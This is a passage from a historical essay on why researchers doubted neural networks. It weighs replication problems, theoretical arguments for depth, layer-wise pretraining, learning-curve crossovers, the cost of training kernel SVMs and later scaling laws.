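But lack of skill is a dangerous excuse, because the defender of a worthless method can use it to dismiss every failed attempt to repeat the results. The excuse needs support from a test that doesn't depend on the defender's skill or honesty. Lasers had such a test, since a working laser could burn things, and so did neural networks. Even if other people can't train a network, anyone with new labelled images can measure the error of one that has already been trained. The organisers of the NIPS contest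 did this in 2003 by scoring entrants' predictions against hidden answers.

The test applies only to networks that are already trained, so it didn't help a biologist who had 500 measurements and no colleague who could train a network. It was reasonable for that biologist to use another method.

### Black magic and later fixes

Simard and colleagues wrote in 2003 that research had slowed because people thought neural networks needed "arcane black magic". They claimed that the best results did not require it, and that some of the specialised tricks might have arisen only because computers had been slow. They had tried several standard refinements, such as momentum (which carries part of each weight change into the next), and dropped them because they did not help on data held out from training.

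One comparison by Simard's team supports the claim. The Bell Labs paper of 1998 reported an error of 1.6 per cent on MNIST for an ordinary network with 1,000 hidden units, trained with simple distortions of the images. Simard's team reported 1.1 per cent for a network with 800 hidden units and the same general kind of distortions. They suggested that theirs did better because computers had become about 30 times as fast in the eight years since the earlier experiments, which allowed hundreds of passes through the data, and because they had used a different measure of error that made training faster. The earlier network had apparently done worse because it had less compute and a less suitable measure of error, and no one could have known this from its score.

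Experts are poor judges of how much expertise a job requires. Simard had worked at Bell Labs and had helped write the 1994 analysis of vanishing gradients. His team had to choose a learning rate, the strength and smoothness of the elastic distortions, and the size of each layer. They reported that the layer sizes were not critical as long as they were large enough, but they had shown this only for MNIST. A stronger test would have been to have newcomers follow the recipe on another problem.

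Deeper networks needed more than patience. In 2010 Xavier Glorot and Yoshua Bengio traced part of their difficulty to a common rule for choosing the starting weights. For a layer whose units each have n inputs, the rule drew each weight at random between −1/√n and 1/√n, which gives a variance of 1/(3n). If all layers have n units and the slopes are close to one, the variance of the backward signal changes at each layer by a factor of

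n × 1/(3n) = 1/3

so after five layers it has fallen to 1/243, and the typical size of the signal to about a sixteenth. Glorot and Bengio drew the weights from a wider range, with a variance of 2/(inputs + outputs), which makes the factor 1. On artificial pictures of simple shapes, this reduced the error of a network with five hidden layers from about 27 to 16 per cent.

Another fix was to replace the curve. A rectified unit outputs its sum if the sum is positive and zero otherwise. Its slope is 1 whenever it is active, so a chain of five active units with weights of one passes back the whole signal. Researchers showed the benefits for deep networks between 2009 and 2011. By then many were using layer-wise pretraining, which Hinton's group introduced in 2006, to find good starting weights. The new units made pretraining less necessary.

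These fixes take a few lines of code and would have run on the computers of 1995. *Efficient BackProp* (1998), by LeCun, Léon Bottou and two colleagues, had already recommended some of them, including setting a unit's initial weights with a variance of one divided by its number of inputs, and using an activation function whose slope near the centre is about 1. Training was therefore difficult partly because this knowledge had not spread. A sceptic in 1998 could not have foreseen how easily the difficulty would be overcome, but had no good reason to think it permanent.

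*A Boo(n) for Evaluating Architecture Performance* (2018) reports that deep learning results were still often hard to replicate, partly because papers omitted details and partly because each training run gives a different result. Neural networks had already transformed image and speech recognition by then, so difficulty in replicating results could not have been a reliable sign that a method would fail.

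### Were the rivals tested more carefully?

Salzberg's criticisms applied to research on classifiers of every kind. He described an unpublished study that had compared 14 variations of several methods with a default classifier on 11 data sets, 154 comparisons in all, and had called a difference significant if chance would produce it less than 5 per cent of the time. Even if all the methods were equally good, about 7.7 of the comparisons should pass this test. If the comparisons are independent, the probability of at least one false finding is

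1 − 0.95¹⁵⁴ ≈ 0.9996

Researchers also used the same few public data sets, and for some of these one survey had collected as many as 75 different published accuracy figures. If 100 groups each compare two equally good methods, about five will find a significant difference by chance, and those five are the most likely to publish. In a paper about careful method, Salzberg misquoted Prechelt's survey, giving the share of algorithms not tested on a real problem as 29 per cent when it was 65 per cent.

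Neither Prechelt nor Flexer surveyed papers on rival methods, so their figures cannot show that work on neural networks was worse than work on those methods. Prechelt mentioned an earlier study of experimental work across computer science, which found that articles in *Neural Computation*, one of the four journals he surveyed, gave a far larger share of their space to evaluation than average. Breiman, responding to the same survey as Bienenstock and Geman, described neural network researchers as practical people who judged every new method by its error rate and would drop networks for anything that worked better. He also complained that they did little systematic research into when one method beats another.

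Published results from kernel methods were easier to repeat and check than those from neural networks, and researchers had fewer opportunities to tune them by accident. An SVM with a Gaussian kernel has two main settings, C and σ, and a user can try every combination from a small grid. Because the training problem is convex, anyone who repeats the work with the same values should get the same classifier. A neural network has a learning rate, a number of layers, a size for each layer, random starting weights and a stopping point, and Salzberg singled out its architecture as having an enormous effect.

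Prechelt listed speech and character recognition among the fields that already had shared collections of test problems, which the neural network journals mostly lacked. Neural networks had their strongest results in character recognition. The poor testing he documented was therefore a good reason to doubt the many new algorithms published in those journals each year, but a much weaker reason to doubt the networks that read digits and cheques.

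## Arguments that depth matters, and why they persuaded few

Supporters of neural networks also made a theoretical argument that some problems need several layers of computation, and that an SVM, which has only two, would need an impossible number of parts to solve them. The circuit theory behind this argument dates from the 1980s, but they used it against kernel methods only between 2005 and 2009. The argument therefore matters little in judging researchers who switched to SVMs in 1998, and more in judging those who were still ignoring neural networks ten years later.

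*Learning Deep Architectures for AI* (Bengio, 2009) defined depth as the number of steps on the longest path from input to output, where each step is one operation from an agreed set. If one kernel comparison counts as a step, an SVM has depth two, because it compares the input with its support vectors and then adds up the weighted results. A neural network with one hidden layer also has depth two. Bengio estimated that the brain's visual areas have 5 to 10 levels.

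### The parity example

The usual illustration is parity, the task of deciding whether a string of d bits contains an odd number of ones. For three bits, the answer is yes for 100, 010, 001 and 111.

A two-layer logical formula for this task is a list of terms joined by "or", in which each term requires some bits to be 1 and others to be 0. A term that ignored one of the bits would accept two strings that differ only in that bit, one of which has an even number of ones and should be rejected. Every term must therefore mention all d bits, and so accepts exactly one string. Half of the 2ᵈ possible strings have an odd number of ones, so the formula needs 2ᵈ⁻¹ terms.

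A deeper circuit can use exclusive-or gates, each of which computes the parity of two bits. The first row of gates takes the bits in pairs, the second row takes the first row's outputs in pairs, and so on. Each gate replaces two values with one, so reducing d bits to one takes d − 1 gates.

| Bits | Terms in the two-layer formula | Gates in the tree | Rows in the tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 8 | 3 | 2 |
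| 8 | 128 | 7 | 3 |
| 16 | 32,768 | 15 | 4 |
| 32 | 2,147,483,648 | 31 | 5 |

In the 1980s Johan Håstad proved more generally that, for every depth k, some functions have a small circuit of depth k + 1 but need an exponentially large one at depth k. Bengio also concluded that a model with far more parts than necessary will probably need far more examples, because training has to use examples to set or select each part.

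Bengio and LeCun (2007), in *Scaling Learning Algorithms towards AI*, went further, writing that Håstad's theorem implied that most functions with a compact deep representation would need a very large shallow one. That does not follow, because the theorem proves only that some do, and those may be rare among the functions anyone wants to learn.

Parity is also a poor example against shallow neural networks, because a unit in a network, unlike a logic gate, can add up its inputs. Suppose the first hidden unit switches on if the string has at least one 1, the second if it has at least two, and so on up to d, the length of the string. The output unit adds the first value, subtracts the second, and keeps alternating. Five ones give 1 − 1 + 1 − 1 + 1 = 1, and four ones give 0. One hidden layer of d units is therefore enough. Bengio and LeCun described almost the same network, but with output weights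 that double from one unit to the next. They counted the size of those weights as a disadvantage, but weights of 1 and −1 work just as well.

### What a local kernel cannot do

The argument was stronger against SVMs with a Gaussian kernel. In *The Curse of Highly Variable Functions for Local Kernel Machines* (NIPS 2005), Bengio, Delalleau and Le Roux bounded how often such a classifier can change its answer along a straight line. Its output is a constant plus one bump for each support vector. With one bump, the output crosses zero at most twice, and by a 2002 theorem, with k bumps of equal width it crosses at most 2k times. So if a line crosses the true boundary 19 times, the SVM needs at least ten support vectors to reproduce all the crossings.

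A Gaussian SVM can need many examples to learn a function with many variations, even when the variations follow a simple rule. For example, the sign of sin(αx), which Burges used to show that a classifier with one adjustable number can have infinite VC dimension, can change 1,000 times along a line. The SVM would need at least 500 support vectors, and so at least 500 examples, to reproduce it. Each example affects the SVM's answer mainly nearby, so the SVM cannot use the regular pattern on one stretch of the line to predict the next.

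Parity is an extreme case because changing any bit changes the answer, so the most similar strings always have opposite labels. Bengio and colleagues proved that a Gaussian SVM needs at least 2ᵈ⁻¹ support vectors to classify every d-bit string correctly. For 20 bits, that is 524,288 examples, half of all possible strings. They also noted that an SVM trained on only some of the strings may give the opposite of the right answer on the others. But if the Gaussian bumps can be centered anywhere, not only on training examples, d + 1 of them are enough. So the difficulty comes from comparing inputs only with stored examples, and a shallow network can avoid it by learning what to compare them with.

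Bengio and LeCun argued that images vary in the same troublesome way. If the letter W slides sideways across a picture, a pixel in its lower half turns from white to black and back four times. To find two small shapes that can each appear in any of 1,000 places, an SVM that matches whole images needs a template for every combination, a million in all. A network with small local detectors needs one for each shape in each place, 2,000 in all. In slides for an August 2006 talk, LeCun (2006) called kernel machines "glorified template matchers". But the network with 2,000 detectors can also be shallow, as he and Bengio acknowledged, so the example supports local detectors more than depth.

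SVM users had several ways to get around the limits of local kernels. Widening a Gaussian kernel makes it less local, but it also flattens the boundary until the classifier is nearly linear. Polynomial kernels are not local, but Bengio and LeCun wrote that they tend to generalise very poorly away from the training data. Someone who knew the task well could design a special kernel, but would have to design another for the next task.

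The argument was also weaker against random forests and boosted trees, which had done best in the comparisons of 2006 and 2008. A single decision tree needs a separate leaf for each region it distinguishes. An ensemble adds a level, the vote among its trees, and Bengio pointed out that the number of regions it can distinguish may grow exponentially with the number of trees.

### Universal approximation

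The standard reply was that one hidden layer is enough. In 1989 George Cybenko proved that a network with one hidden layer and enough units can approximate any continuous function on a bounded region to any desired accuracy. SVMs with a Gaussian kernel also have this property, called universal approximation. In slides from December 2007, LeCun (2007) asked himself why anyone would need deep methods if shallow ones can approximate anything.

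He answered that the theorems do not limit how many units "enough" might be. The two-layer formula for parity is universal in the same sense, but it needs two billion terms for 32 bits. Bengio and LeCun used the word "denial" for the belief that a Gaussian kernel and a generalisation bound made anything else unnecessary.

A careful defender of SVMs could argue that one hidden layer was enough in practice as well as in principle. In 1993 Andrew Barron showed that for one broad class of functions, those without too much rapid variation, the squared error of a network with one layer of n hidden units falls in proportion to 1/n, however many inputs there are. The argument holds if the functions that matter belong to such a class, and the results on digits gave no reason to doubt that they do. On the original MNIST data a Gaussian SVM had an error of 1.4 per cent, and Simard's ordinary network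 with 800 hidden units had 1.6. Images of digits have hundreds of pixels but differ from one another in far fewer ways, and the difficulty for a local method such as the Gaussian SVM depends on the number of ways they differ.

Bengio and LeCun agreed that MNIST was especially favourable to templates, and turned to a harder collection called NORB. It contains photographs of 50 toys in five categories, such as trucks and four-legged animals, from 162 viewpoints and under six kinds of lighting. Networks and SVMs learned from 25 toys and had to classify the other 25. In the harder version, with 291,600 pairs of training images, the toys varied in position and size and stood against cluttered backgrounds. Bengio and LeCun expected that an SVM would need separate templates for different backgrounds and a convolutional network would not, and reported that their experiments confirmed this.

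The large comparisons had left out this kind of test, so it should have mattered to anyone interested in photographs. It was weaker evidence about depth, because the convolutional network had both more layers and built-in knowledge of images, and the experiment did not separate their effects.

### Compact but hard to learn

A compact representation is of little use if training can't find it, and on this point the parity example weakens the case for depth. Suppose the label is the parity of an unknown subset of the d input bits, and a learner has to discover which bits are in it. There are 2ᵈ possible subsets, and the parities of any two of them agree on exactly half of all d-bit strings.

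Backpropagation adjusts weights using averages over examples. The part of each average that depends on the right answer is a correlation between the labels and some function of the input. If the labels are +1 and −1 and the function also stays between those values, the squares of its correlations with all 2ᵈ parities add up to at most 1. The typical correlation is therefore no larger than

√(1/2ᵈ) = 2^(−d/2)

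which for d = 30 is about 1/32,800. Chance variation in an average over n examples is about 1/√n, so it takes roughly a billion examples to notice a signal of that size. A deeper network faces the same problem. In 1993 Michael Kearns had proved that parities defeat every efficient method that learns only from statistical averages.

The examples contain enough information to identify the function, since each gives an equation in 30 unknowns, and a little over 30 examples are usually enough to solve for them by elimination. Networks can also learn small parities easily, including the two-bit case, the exclusive-or that Norvig's program learned. But gradient descent could not learn parity on long strings, and parity was the function that best showed the advantage of deep circuits.

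Bengio and LeCun knew that their argument needed a learner as well as a representation. They noted that a method that preferred functions with short computer programs would learn parity from few examples, but said they were not proposing such a method.

### Do real tasks need depth?

Bengio also conceded that the circuit theorems did not prove that the functions needed for artificial intelligence require deep architectures. His reasons for believing that they do were less formal. People describe a scene as objects made of parts, and parts as shapes made of edges. An edge detector that helps to recognise a man also helps to recognise a chair, so a method that learns edges once can reuse them across thousands of categories. A method that uses separate templates for each category cannot share anything between them.

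The leading vision systems of the time gave this some support. They passed an image through several stages, such as detecting edges and evening out contrast, before an SVM or a linear classifier made the decision. Engineers had designed most of those stages by hand, so a sceptic could fairly conclude that vision needed several stages but that people designed them better than backpropagation did. Bengio and LeCun called hand design "defeatism", arguing that someone would have to repeat the work for every new task, but they acknowledged that it often gave quick results and needed little labelled data.

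The strongest evidence against these arguments was experimental. Bengio and LeCun wrote that, until very recently, empirical studies had often found deep networks no better than networks with one or two hidden layers, and frequently worse. Bengio mentioned many more unpublished failures. A network with an extra layer can represent nearly everything that the smaller one can, so the problem had to be in training. Vanishing gradients, which researchers had analysed in the early 1990s, were probably part of the cause. Convolutional networks were the exception. They trained well with five to seven layers, for reasons that Bengio still called unclear in 2009.

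In Laudan's terms, the theory gave researchers good reason to pursue deep networks but little reason to accept them. A proof that deep networks could be better if they could be trained was of no practical use to someone who needed a classifier in 2005.

### Layer-wise pretraining

In 2006 Hinton, Simon Osindero and Yee-Whye Teh published a way round the training problem. They first trained the network one layer at a time without labels. The first layer, a small network called a restricted Boltzmann machine, learned to model the images by assigning high probability to patterns like them. Its outputs became the training data for the second layer, and so on. The researchers then added an output layer and adjusted the whole network using backpropagation with labels. The procedure thus differed from ordinary training only in starting backpropagation from these learned weights instead of random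 ones.

Bengio and LeCun reported that a network trained in this way had an error rate of 0.95 per cent on MNIST, compared with 1.4 per cent for the Gaussian SVM and 1.53 per cent for an ordinary network with two hidden layers. The network made about 45 fewer mistakes than the SVM on the 10,000 test images, a difference of three standard errors if the mistakes are independent. The comparison was also fairer to SVMs than earlier ones, because this network, unlike a convolutional one, did not use information about which pixels are neighbours.

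In follow-up experiments on MNIST and other data sets, Bengio's group got similar gains after replacing the Boltzmann machines with auto-encoders, small networks that learn to encode their input and then reconstruct it. Pretrained deep networks made fewer errors than both shallow networks and deep networks of the same design that started from random weights, even after the group had tried many layer sizes for each. *Greedy Layer-Wise Training of Deep Networks*, the paper on these experiments, also used parity to explain why shallow methods might need so many examples.

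Convolutional networks gained little from pretraining. Pretraining the first layer of one network cut its error on MNIST from 0.70 to 0.60 per cent, a difference of ten test images and less than one standard error.

Nobody was sure why pretraining worked. Some deep networks that started from random weights fitted the training set perfectly and still did worse on new images than pretrained ones, which suggested that pretraining led to solutions that generalised better. But in an experiment on ten million distorted digits, where overfitting should hardly matter, a network that used the first 2.5 million examples for pretraining still reached a lower error than one trained with labels throughout. This suggested that pretraining improved optimisation. Pretraining also tended to do harm when the network was too small.

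Most of the careful evidence came from experiments on digits, and Bengio wondered in a footnote whether the field had relied on them for "maybe too many years". By 2009 he could also list successes with text, recordings of human movement and information retrieval. He described learning each layer without labels as crucial to every method that had successfully trained deep networks up to then, except for convolutional networks.

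He and his allies turned out to be wrong about that. LeCun told Mitchell that he, Hinton, Bengio and Andrew Ng had been obsessed with the idea, and that it "wasn't useful". With rectified units, proper normalisation and a few other tricks, backpropagation could train all the layers together from the start. A sceptic who doubted in 2007 that pretraining was the key to deep learning would have been right. But the experiments had shown that an ordinary network could improve with depth, and from then on the poor record of deep networks was a much weaker reason to dismiss them.

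### Later theorems about depth

The gap in the parity argument, that a shallow neural network can compute parity cheaply, closed only after deep learning had succeeded. In 2015 Matus Telgarsky published a separation for networks of rectified units. It relies on a function shaped like a tent, which rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to ½ and falls back to 0 as x goes on to 1:

t(x) = 2 × max(0, x) − 4 × max(0, x − ½)

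Two rectified units can compute a tent function t, which rises in a straight line and then falls in one. Applying t to its own output gives two tents side by side, a third application gives four, and k applications give 2ᵏ⁻¹ tents made of 2ᵏ straight pieces. Twenty layers of two units each therefore produce more than a million pieces. A network with a single input and one hidden layer of m rectified units has at most m + 1 pieces, so it needs over a million units to match this. If it has far fewer, many of its straight pieces must each span many tents, and it gets a large share of the points wrong.

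Ronen Eldan and Ohad Shamir published another separation at about the same time. According to the survey *Approximation Theory for Neural Networks* (2026), they found functions that a network with two hidden layers can express with a moderate width but a network with one hidden layer can express only with a width exponential in the number of inputs.

Unlike the results on logic circuits from the 1980s, these theorems are about neural networks, but they share the old weakness. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) limits Telgarsky's result to "some explicit functions" and describes its value as conceptual. *Provable Learning of Random Hierarchy Models and Hierarchical Shallow-to-Deep Chaining* (2026) notes that most separations compare what two-layer and three-layer networks can represent, and that Telgarsky's proof relies on extreme oscillations. Few photographs or sentences obviously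 have such oscillations.

Sceptics in 2007 could have asked whether training can find the deep solution, and theorists are still working on that question. *Algorithmic Separation between Constant-Depth and Logarithmic-Depth Neural Networks* (2026) calls it unclear whether differences in representation explain the practical advantage of deep networks. It offers what it describes as the first algorithmic separation, meaning one that takes training into account, between networks of fixed depth and networks whose depth grows logarithmically with the size of the problem. Its target functions build complicated features out of simpler ones, level by level. A deep network provably learns them efficiently, and no network of fixed depth can approximate them unless its weights are very large. But the targets are artificial, and the proof is for layers trained one at a time, as Hinton's group did in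 2006, while practitioners now train them all together.

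## Comparing methods at one size or along a growth curve

In 2007 theorists could not prove that neural networks would outperform other methods on larger problems, but experimenters could have looked for signs of it by training each method on 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 examples and seeing which improved fastest. Statlog and the comparisons of 2006 and 2008 trained every method on one amount of data per problem, and their rankings might have been different with ten times as much.

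A learning curve plots a method's test error against the number of training examples. If the curves of two methods cross, the crossover is the number of examples at which both have the same test error.

### An invented crossover

Suppose that methods A and B have these test errors after training on n examples:

A: 0.08 + 2 × n^(−0.5)

B: 0.02 + 4 × n^(−0.4)

The first number in each formula is the floor, the error that would remain with unlimited data. The rest shrinks as n grows.

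| Training examples | Error of A | Error of B |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 14.3% | 27.2% |
| 10,000 | 10.0% | 12.0% |
| 100,000 | 8.6% | 6.0% |
| 1,000,000 | 8.2% | 3.6% |

The curves cross near 22,000 examples. Someone with 1,000 examples should use A, which makes about half as many mistakes as B at that size, but with a million examples A makes more than twice as many.

A researcher with only 10,000 examples could still have suspected this. Between 1,000 and 10,000 examples, A's error falls by less than a third and B's by more than half. That is a weak reason to expect a crossover, because B's two errors also fit a curve that falls faster at first but levels off at 10 per cent and never gets as low as A's. A researcher would need at least a third measurement to tell the two curves apart.

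### Predicting a learning curve in 1993

Researchers at Bell Labs already had a method for choosing between classifiers without training every candidate on a full database. In *Learning Curves*, Cortes, Jackel and colleagues (1993) warned that the best classifier on a small sample might not be the best on all the data. They proposed extrapolating each classifier's learning curve from a few measurements that took little compute. Vapnik was a co-author, so one of the inventors of the SVM knew the risk of comparing methods at a single size.

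They assumed that the test error falls towards a floor, a, and that the training error rises towards the same floor:

test error = a + b / n^α

training error = a − b / n^α

The test and training errors add up to 2a and differ by 2b / n^α. For example, a hypothetical classifier has a test error of 6 per cent and a training error of 2 per cent with 1,000 examples, and 5 and 3 per cent with 4,000. The sum is 8 both times, so the floor, a, is 4 per cent. The difference halves from 4 points to 2 when the data quadruples, so α is 0.5. With 64,000 examples, the difference should be half a point and the test error 4.25 per cent.

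Cortes and her colleagues first tried the method on a linear classifier that separated the digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9. From measurements on 2,560 digits or fewer, they predicted its errors on much larger training sets very closely. They then compared LeNet, the Bell Labs convolutional network, with a version that had more filters. Three measurements suggested that with 60,000 training digits the larger network would make less than half as many mistakes as the original. That justified three weeks of training, and the result agreed well with the prediction.

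By 1993 there was published evidence that a convolutional network could gain a lot from being larger and having more data, and that a researcher could predict the gain. The paper covered only handwritten digits and compared one network with another. It did not include the same curves for LeNet and an SVM side by side, which would have been more useful to anyone choosing between them in 1998.

The team also noticed that the exponent α was smaller on harder tasks, where the floor was higher. They had seen this only in one kind of classifier, on three tasks, and had no theory to explain it. If it also held for photographs, researchers would have needed far more photographs than digits to estimate where a network's curve would level off.

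### A billion words

Some of the longest learning curves of the period came from research on language. Banko and Brill (2001), in *Scaling to Very Very Large Corpora for Natural Language Disambiguation*, trained programs to choose between words that people confuse, such as "then" and "than". The task needs no hand labeling, because well-edited text already contains the right word. Banko and Brill collected a billion words, whereas earlier researchers had used a million or fewer.

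They compared four methods. Winnow and the perceptron each learn a single layer of weights. Naive Bayes counts how often each nearby word appears with each answer and combines the counts as if they were independent. The fourth method looks up which answer appeared most often between the same two neighbouring words. All four kept improving up to a billion words, and their curves were roughly straight lines on a logarithmic scale, where each step multiplies the data by ten.

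Accuracy in choosing between "among" and "between" rose from 81.8 per cent with a million words of data to 90.2 per cent with a billion. The error rate therefore fell by almost half, or by about a fifth for each tenfold increase in data.

The ranking of the methods also changed. Banko and Brill reported in a companion paper, *Mitigating the Paucity-of-Data Problem*, that the look-up method was among the best at a million words and the worst at a billion. The paper also includes a curve for winnow that stops at a million words, the usual limit at the time. On an ordinary scale, the curve appears to flatten by that point, which could easily mislead a reader into concluding that more text would bring only minor gains.

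Combining methods was another standard recommendation that failed with large amounts of text. In Banko and Brill's tests, a vote among three of the methods beat the best single method on small amounts of text. Beyond a million words, voting added little, and on the largest amounts it did worse than the best single method.

Anyone who read these papers in 2001 had good reason to distrust rankings from small data sets, but no particular reason to prefer neural networks, because none of the methods had a hidden layer. The more obvious lesson was that data mattered more than the choice of method, since the worst method with about 20 million words beat the best one with a million. In 2009 Alon Halevy, Peter Norvig and Fernando Pereira of Google similarly argued that simple models with a lot of data usually beat elaborate models with less. Researchers who believed this might well have collected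 more data and kept their simple methods.

### How often the curves crossed

In *Tree Induction vs. Logistic Regression*, Perlich, Provost and Simonoff (2003) compared logistic regression with C4.5, the decision tree program that Statlog had also used. They looked for crossovers on 36 two-class data sets, which ranged from roughly a thousand to two million examples. Logistic regression adds up weighted measurements and turns the total into a probability, so without extra features it can draw only a flat boundary between the classes.

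Logistic regression tended to win on small training sets and trees on large ones, often within the same problem. To show how much this mattered, they chose the amount of data for each problem so as to favour one method and then counted the results:

| Amounts of data that favour | Trees more accurate | Tie | Logistic regression more accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trees | 22 | 13 | 1 |
| Logistic regression | 8 | 14 | 14 |

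A researcher who tested each problem with only one amount of data could honestly have gotten a result anywhere between these two rows. An earlier comparison found logistic regression more accurate than C4.5 on data sets from the UCI repository, and Perlich and colleagues thought this was at least partly because the data sets were small. Most of the problems in the 2014 comparison that ranked random forests first also came from UCI.

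The usual explanation for such crossovers is flexibility. A method limited to flat boundaries can find a good one from few examples, but if the true boundary is curved, its error stays high however much data it gets. A tree needs more data but can then reach a lower error. Where the classes were hard to separate, logistic regression often stayed ahead because the trees fit the noise.

But in 1996 Ron Kohavi drew learning curves for trees and naive Bayes on nine UCI data sets, and the leading method changed with size on only one of them. He thought that most of the curves would not cross even with much more data. Even if crossovers were common, the argument from flexibility also applied to other methods, since nearest neighbour and SVMs with a Gaussian kernel are at least as flexible as most networks.

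Perlich and colleagues remarked that learning curves had been common in machine learning research more than a decade earlier but had since become rare. It is fair to criticize the whole field, including neural network researchers, for having largely stopped using a suitable tool.

By 2010 the same problem had appeared in computer vision. Deng, Berg and colleagues (2010), in *What does classifying more than 10,000 image categories tell us?*, used 9 million ImageNet photographs, half for training and half for testing. They described each photograph by counting typical small patches, a hand-designed method, and classified the counts. With 200 categories, linear SVMs were clearly more accurate than nearest neighbour, but with 7,404 or more, nearest neighbour was ahead by about half a percentage point. That gap is several times the expected variation and equal to 11 to 16 per cent of the accuracy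 at that scale.

Their explanation was that they had trained one SVM for each category, and the right one had to score higher than thousands of others. The experiment increased the number of categories while keeping the images per category about the same, so it was not strictly a learning curve, and it included no neural network. But it was direct evidence that a ranking of methods from a few hundred categories could not be trusted for thousands.

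### The cost of using more data

A learning curve leaves out the time it takes to train on the extra examples. Bottou and Bousquet (2007), in *The Tradeoffs of Large Scale Learning*, added it to the theory by splitting a trained model's excess error, the amount by which it exceeds the lowest possible error, into three parts:

excess error = approximation error + estimation error + optimisation error

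Approximation error arises because the best function that a method can represent may be worse than the best possible one. Estimation error arises because the method chooses a function using only n examples. These two parts correspond to the older trade-off between too little capacity and too much. Optimisation error, the new part, arises when training stops before finding the best fit to the examples.

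On a small-scale problem, the researcher runs out of examples before running out of training time. They can therefore train until the optimisation error is negligible, and the older theory applies. On a large-scale problem, time runs out first, and a rough fit to many examples can be better than an exact fit to a few.

In their comparison of training procedures, the worst method for finding an exact minimum was, surprisingly, the best for learning. Ordinary gradient descent goes through all the examples before each adjustment of the weights, while stochastic gradient descent adjusts them after each example. This makes stochastic gradient descent a poor way to find an exact minimum, but the time it needs to reach a given accuracy does not depend, to a first approximation, on the number of examples. Halving the error that more training and more data can remove roughly doubles the time stochastic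 gradient descent needs. It multiplies the time ordinary gradient descent needs by about two to four, depending on the problem, if one ignores slowly growing terms.

This weakened one argument for SVMs. Their training problem has an exact solution, but when time is short, finding it is not worth the extra computation. The result did not favour neural networks directly, because the proof assumed a convex problem and a model linear in its weights, and a linear SVM trained with stochastic gradient descent gained just as much. But researchers who had trained networks one example at a time for years could cite it in support of the practice.

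SVMs with kernels were in a worse position. In the form that most solvers use, the training problem contains a term for every pair of examples:

αᵢ × αⱼ × yᵢ × yⱼ × K(xᵢ, xⱼ)

With 60,000 examples there are 3.6 billion such terms, counting each pair in both orders, and storing their kernel values at four bytes each takes about 14 gigabytes. With a million examples there are a trillion terms, which take 4 terabytes. According to *Making Large-Scale SVM Learning Practical* (1998), which describes a faster solver called SVMlight, such problems quickly become intractable in both memory and time.

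Faster solvers avoid storing all the values by working on a few examples at a time, but their computation still grows faster than the data. Suppose one training example in ten becomes a support vector. To check a solution, the program must compare each of the n examples with n/10 support vectors. That takes 360 million comparisons for 60,000 examples and 100 billion for a million, about 280 times as many for 17 times the data. A neural network of fixed size takes only about 17 times as long to go through the larger set.

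This advantage was hard to see on the data sets of the 1990s. Backprop took 77 hours on Statlog's 15,000 letters, which would have looked like evidence that networks in particular could not cope with large problems. Networks also need many passes through the data, and a larger data set helps most when the network is larger too, which makes each example take longer.

Kernel users also found ways to shorten training. Deng and colleagues estimated that training their most accurate kind of SVM exactly would take more than 100 years on one processor. Approximating the kernel cut this to six years, which they could spread over a cluster of 66 machines. But Glasmachers (2022), in *Recipe for Fast Large-scale SVM Training*, still described accurate kernel SVMs as slow to train, and wrote that the growth of data was making this worse.

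### Handwritten digits from the 1990s to 2003

The MNIST results that Simard and colleagues compiled in 2003 include figures for similar networks about eight years apart. This makes them a good place to test whether anyone could have seen neural networks' errors fall steadily as computers became faster and data sets larger. All the figures in the table are test errors.

| Network and distortions of the training images | Bell Labs, reported in 1998 | Simard's team, 2003 |
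|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network, no distortions | – | 1.6% |
| Ordinary network, simple distortions | 1.6% | 1.1% |
| Ordinary network, elastic distortions | – | 0.7% |
| Convolutional network, simple distortions | 0.8% | 0.6% |
| Convolutional network, elastic distortions | – | 0.4% |

Both kinds of network improved by a quarter or more with simple distortions, on hardware about 30 times as fast. The 2003 column is also roughly a learning curve, since each distorted copy is an extra training example. The ordinary network's error fell from 1.6 to 1.1 to 0.7 per cent as it got more and better copies. Simard and colleagues concluded that the quality of a learned system depends mainly on the size and quality of its training set, and cited Banko and Brill in support.

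The two columns differ in more than hardware. Simard's team also trained its networks with a different measure of error from the Bell Labs group's. With elastic distortions, this change alone lowered the ordinary network's test error from 0.9 to 0.7 per cent. The team's convolutional network also had a simpler design than LeNet-5, so these figures don't show how much of the gain came from compute.

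The convolutional network's improvement from 80 mistakes to 60 could also be due to chance. If the mistakes are independent, it is only 1.7 standard errors, while the ordinary network's improvement from 160 to 110 is about three.

Simard's team trained on 50,000 digits, with another 10,000 set aside to choose the settings. They found that using more than 5 filters in the first layer brought no improvement, nor did using 100 rather than 50 in the second. The best number of units in the next layer was 100. Ten years earlier, Cortes and colleagues had more than halved LeNet's errors by adding filters, but LeNet had been a very small network. Once a network was large enough for the 50,000 digits, extra filters could learn nothing more from them, so a researcher testing larger networks in 2003 would have found a flat curve.

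The rival SVM's error had also fallen, from 1.1 per cent in 1995 to 0.6 per cent in Simard's table. That was a larger gain than the convolutional network had made with simple distortions over about the same period, though much of the SVM's gain came from adding shifted copies to the training data.

A power law will fit any two points exactly, so two points cannot show whether the error follows one. If a thirtyfold increase in compute had caused the whole fall in error from 1.6 to 1.1 per cent, the exponent would be 0.11, and the convolutional network's would be 0.08. A sceptic could not have worked out from either exponent whether the error would keep falling at that rate, or whether it would do so on anything except digits. The sceptic could reasonably have asked for a curve with five or six points on a varied set of photographs. Researchers could have drawn one from 2004 using the NORB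 photographs of toys, although training at several sizes took a lot of computing time before they moved the work to graphics processors.

### What later scaling laws established

In 2017 Joel Hestness and colleagues at Baidu measured such curves on a large scale by training deep networks for translation, language modelling, image classification and speech recognition on data sets of many different sizes. In each field the error fell as a power of the amount of data, the form that Cortes and colleagues had used in 1993. The exponents were mostly well below 0.5, so the error fell more slowly than the older theory suggested, but predictably.

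Hestness and colleagues also described a region of very small data sets where a network does little better than guessing and its curve is almost flat. Someone who tried a network on a few hundred examples of a hard problem, then doubled the data, could have seen no gain and given up before reaching the sizes at which more data helps.

In 2020 Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and colleagues at OpenAI published similar laws for language models. They measured the loss, which is lower when a model gives a higher probability to the word fragment that actually comes next. The loss fell as a power of the number of weights, the amount of text and the compute. Some of these trends held over a factor of more than ten million, while the MNIST results covered a factor of about 30 in computer speed. When model size and data grew in the best proportion, the exponent for compute was about 0.05, so ten times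 the compute lowered the loss by about 11 per cent.

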